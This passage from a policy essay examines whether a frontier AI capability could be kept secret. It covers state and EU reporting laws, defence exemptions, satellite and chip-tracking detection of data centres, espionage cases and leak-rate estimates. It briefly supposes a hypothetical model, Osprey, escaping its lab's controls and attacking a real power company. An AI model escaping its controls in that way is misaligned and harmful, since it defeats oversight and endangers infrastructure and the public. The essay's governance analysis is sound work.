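| EU AI Act and Code | Perhaps a notice of computing power, if the company plans to sell Osprey in Europe | Probably nothing |

Even the officials may not learn much. The Californian and New York summaries cover risks from internal use, such as Osprey escaping its controls and attacking a real power company. If the company judged its controls to be strong, it could write a short, reassuring summary that mentions the test in one sentence or leaves it out.

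Suppose that on 1 September 2027 the company lets forty partners use Osprey. Both state laws would require it to publish a transparency report by that day, nine months after it first saw the capability. If it never gives Osprey to anyone outside the company, that deadline never applies. The laws therefore do more to make companies report at release than to limit how long they can withhold a result before release. Neither law stops the company from announcing the result in January, as OpenAI announced its early evidence about Astra.

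A company that had made Anthropic's promise would have to consider covering Osprey in its next public risk report. Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, the company would report a jump in cyber ability within 90 days, though perhaps only to regulators.

### The same capability in a defence ministry's laboratory

If a defence ministry had trained Osprey in its own laboratory, none of these laws would require it to report anything, even in confidence.

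New York's law applies to a "person", which it defines as an individual, a company or "any other nongovernmental organization". It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium that New York helps to fund, and academic research at the state's accredited universities. California's law doesn't define "person", but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. American states also generally cannot regulate how federal agencies operate.

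The EU Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever builds or operates them. This exempts French defence laboratories as well as American ones from these duties. China's 2023 rules on generative AI likewise do not cover organisations that develop and use it without offering a service to the public. The Seoul commitments and the White House accord apply only to the companies that signed them.

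The law is less clear if a private company builds Osprey for the ministry. In California, giving the ministry the model to use would probably count as deployment, because the ministry is a third party. The company would then have to publish a report, though it could redact whatever national security required. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so a federal contract that forbade publication could remove the duty altogether.

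New York's law has no such clause about contracts, though it allows the same redactions. A company that redacted information would still have to describe what kind it had removed and why, as far as security allowed. An attentive reader might infer from the description that there was something to hide, as Flerov did from the missing physics papers.

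## Whether a state could keep a frontier AI programme secret

No law makes a defence ministry report on its own AI laboratory, so outsiders will learn about the work only if they detect it, spy on it or hear from somebody inside. The ministry may want to hide that the programme exists, that it has reached a particular capability, or how the capability works, and some of these are much harder to hide than others. The difficulty also depends on who the ministry is hiding them from, because a rival's intelligence service can find out things the country's own legislators never hear about.

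### Finding the site

The chips that train AI models give off a great deal of heat, and their cooling equipment is usually visible from above. Epoch AI, a research group, maps data centres from commercial satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation as signs to look for. Epoch can estimate how much power the computers use by counting and measuring the fans. Its checks suggest that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

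The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when land clearing began. In June 2025 a satellite image showed coloured streaks from moving fans, a sign that the first building was running. By August 2026 Epoch estimated the site's computing power at 81,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Anyone watching from the start would have had 20 months' warning before the site could train anything.

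Small sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how the detectable signs of a site weaken as it gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Outward signs | Detectable if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | With difficulty |
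| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | None, since it fits in a 12-metre container | Hardly at all |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and informants. But Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out an actively concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. A state with less efficient chips would find it harder to hide a site. The Chinese data centre at Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, twice the figure in the table, so a Chinese site would need roughly twice the power for the same computing.

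A small site can still do a large training run, given enough time. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would need almost ten months to do 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law, while 100,000 would need one month. Satellites therefore can't be relied on to detect every training run above a given size.

Chip sales can also reveal a programme. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect further work could trace much of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even classified government programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

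In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips over searching for buildings. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which uses about as much power as 5,500 American homes, but the chips come from fewer than 20 factories. A government with chip factories on its own territory could still secretly divert some of the output.

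Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers could escape monitoring based on site size by splitting training among many small sites. However, he extrapolates from small experiments and thinks chip registries, whistleblowers and intelligence work could restore detection. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* presents this as less of a concern because so few buyers can afford that many chips.

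Investigators can also look for a secret programme by tracking the people who work on it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests checking financial records for unusual hiring and chip rentals, interviewing researchers and those close to them, and monitoring what scientists publish. These methods would work best against a programme that recruits well-known researchers and moves them to a new site, and would reveal much less about a company whose staff work on a secret project in their usual office.

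A rival with satellites, informants and sales records would probably notice a new site built for a frontier programme. The public might notice too, since anyone can buy satellite images. Epoch's database, which relies mostly on public sources, covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing in December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent.

### Working out what a programme can do

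A satellite image can show that a site is large enough to train a frontier model, but it cannot show test results. Epoch often does not know who is using a site, or how much of it, because the rental agreements are secret. Training uses the same chips as serving customers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can detect, within a day, most training runs hidden in declared customer work. However, someone has to install the meter, and its readings would not show what the new model can do, such as whether it could hack into a power company.

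A state may not need a new site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. If the US government borrowed that share of Colossus 2 for a secret project, it would have as much computing capacity as Horinger, and the satellite images would look the same as before. Testing a company's existing model for a new ability would require even less capacity.

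Better algorithms further weaken the link between computing power and capability. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. An analyst who judged a programme by the size of its site would badly underestimate one that had found a better algorithm, which is the kind of advance a programme would most want to hide.

A rival may therefore know about a programme for years and still have to guess what it has achieved. In May 2025 Mike Kuiken, a member of a US commission that studies China, said of China's AI developers, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. That assumption may be prudent, but it concerns work that Americans cannot see, and a government needs a source inside the programme to know more.

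### Spies and leakers

*Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026), evidence given to the same commission, describes American AI companies as relative newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies. According to the indictment, reported in Silicon UK's *Former Google Chinese Staffer Charged With Stealing AI Secrets*, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Some described the building blocks of the data centres that Google uses to train large models. SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024) reports that Google apparently noticed only in December 2023. If the charges are accurate, that was about 19 months after the uploads began.

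In a more recent case, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, in October 2026 and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that OpenAI found the device on 30 September, about two days after somebody plugged it into the back of a television. The company said it had no sign that he had taken model weights or source code.

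These remain allegations. *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that the complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. The charge is illegal interception, not spying for a foreign state. Still, the case shows why it is easier to steal knowledge of what a model can do than of how to train it. An executive can reveal in one sentence that a model has broken into a hardened network, but explaining how to train the model takes many files.

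Other claims of spying are weaker. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* mentions a former AI researcher who suggested, without offering evidence, that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic.

News of OpenAI's Q* and Claude Mythos Preview also reached the public before their developers announced them. Information has leaked from Chinese laboratories too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* analyses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses its computing infrastructure and Huawei's AI systems in detail. In each case, outsiders learned that something existed, and sometimes roughly what it could do, but not enough to reproduce it.

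Whistleblower laws, like California's, mostly help information reach officials. Staff at US intelligence agencies can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, and through that office to the congressional intelligence committees, but they risk prosecution if they give classified information to the press. European Union law protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, but it does not cover classified information. If these laws work as intended, a legislature's intelligence committee might learn of a secret capability while the public does not. An employee may also have nothing to report, because a capability does not in itself break any rule.

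### How long many people can keep a secret

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to measure how quickly shared secrets come out in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). Suppose *N* people know a secret and each has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing it in a given year. He put the chance that it comes out within *t* years at

1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

Grimes estimated the chance that any one person who knows a secret will expose it in a given year. He used three secrets that became public: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated. His estimates ran from about 4 to 245 in a million. At the lowest rate, a secret shared by 2,500 people has a 5 per cent chance of coming out within five years.

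The formula underestimates the risk for very large groups. The part in square brackets can never exceed 1, so even a secret known to everyone on Earth would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year. Replacing that part with *pN* fixes this and barely changes the result for small groups.

The estimates of *p* are also doubtful. Grimes used only secrets that had come out, which makes people look less discreet than they are. But for PRISM he counted about 30,000 people, roughly the NSA's whole staff. Most of them had probably never heard of it, so counting them makes people look more discreet than they are.

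Dragonfly, Google's project to build a censored search engine for China, may be a better comparison for AI companies. The Intercept revealed it in August 2018, about 16 months after work began, when a few hundred employees knew about it. If 300 people knew and there was a 50% chance of exposure by then, the rate was about 1,700 in a million per person per year. The table uses the simpler formula to show the chance of exposure within one year.

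| People who know | Grimes's lowest rate | Grimes's highest rate | Dragonfly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 1% | 8% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 12% | 58% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 71% | Over 99% |

One project is weak evidence for a leak rate, and Dragonfly angered many of Google's employees on moral grounds. Bletchley Park's staff, by contrast, believed in their work, had signed secrecy undertakings and mostly returned to other jobs after the war. About 9,000 people worked there at its peak, and their secret stayed out of general public knowledge for 29 years after the war. Grimes's highest rate would imply about 64 leaks in that time, and his lowest a 66 per cent chance of at least one.

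The formula also leaves out inference, spying and accidents such as the Mythos leak. The Soviets had a spy at Bletchley during the war, so a calculation of when the British public would find out cannot show when the Soviets did.

### A few months or several years

The argument that secrecy would fail within months starts with the AI industry's current workforce. Thousands of people work at the leading companies, they know people at rival companies, and many have never held a security clearance. A government could vet them, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that a standard American background check alone can take months or years. A programme set up in a hurry would have to employ people before their checks were finished or do without them.

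However, the group could be much smaller if AI did much of the research, as Kokotajlo expects in his AI Futures Project essay. If 50 people knew, the Dragonfly rate would give a 35 per cent chance of public exposure within five years. They could work in a company's existing data centre, where the technicians would not need to know what the chips were computing. AI could also help guard the secret. OpenAI said it used its own models to work out who had planted the recording device.

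AI systems can also expose a programme, as the attack on Hugging Face exposed an unnamed OpenAI model. A programme that replaces 500 researchers with AI agents has fewer people who might leak information, but it has to keep those agents from doing anything outsiders would notice.

A small group could plausibly hide a capability from the public for several years. Hiding it from a capable rival for that long would be much harder, because one recruited insider or hidden microphone would be enough to expose it. The method might stay secret longer than the capability, but only until a competitor steals it or finds it independently.

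Outside evaluators could supply the most useful evidence about which case is right. They could list every strong model they found inside the companies and check how many the press had already reported. If the press had reported nine out of ten, AI secrets would seem to leak quickly, but if it had reported only two, known leaks would be a poor guide to what remains hidden.

It would also help to know how many people can use each company's strongest internal model. If that number fell while the models kept improving, the small-group case would look stronger. It would also look stronger if known models and paying customers could not account for a growing amount of computing, or if a group of prominent researchers stopped both publishing and changing jobs at about the same time.
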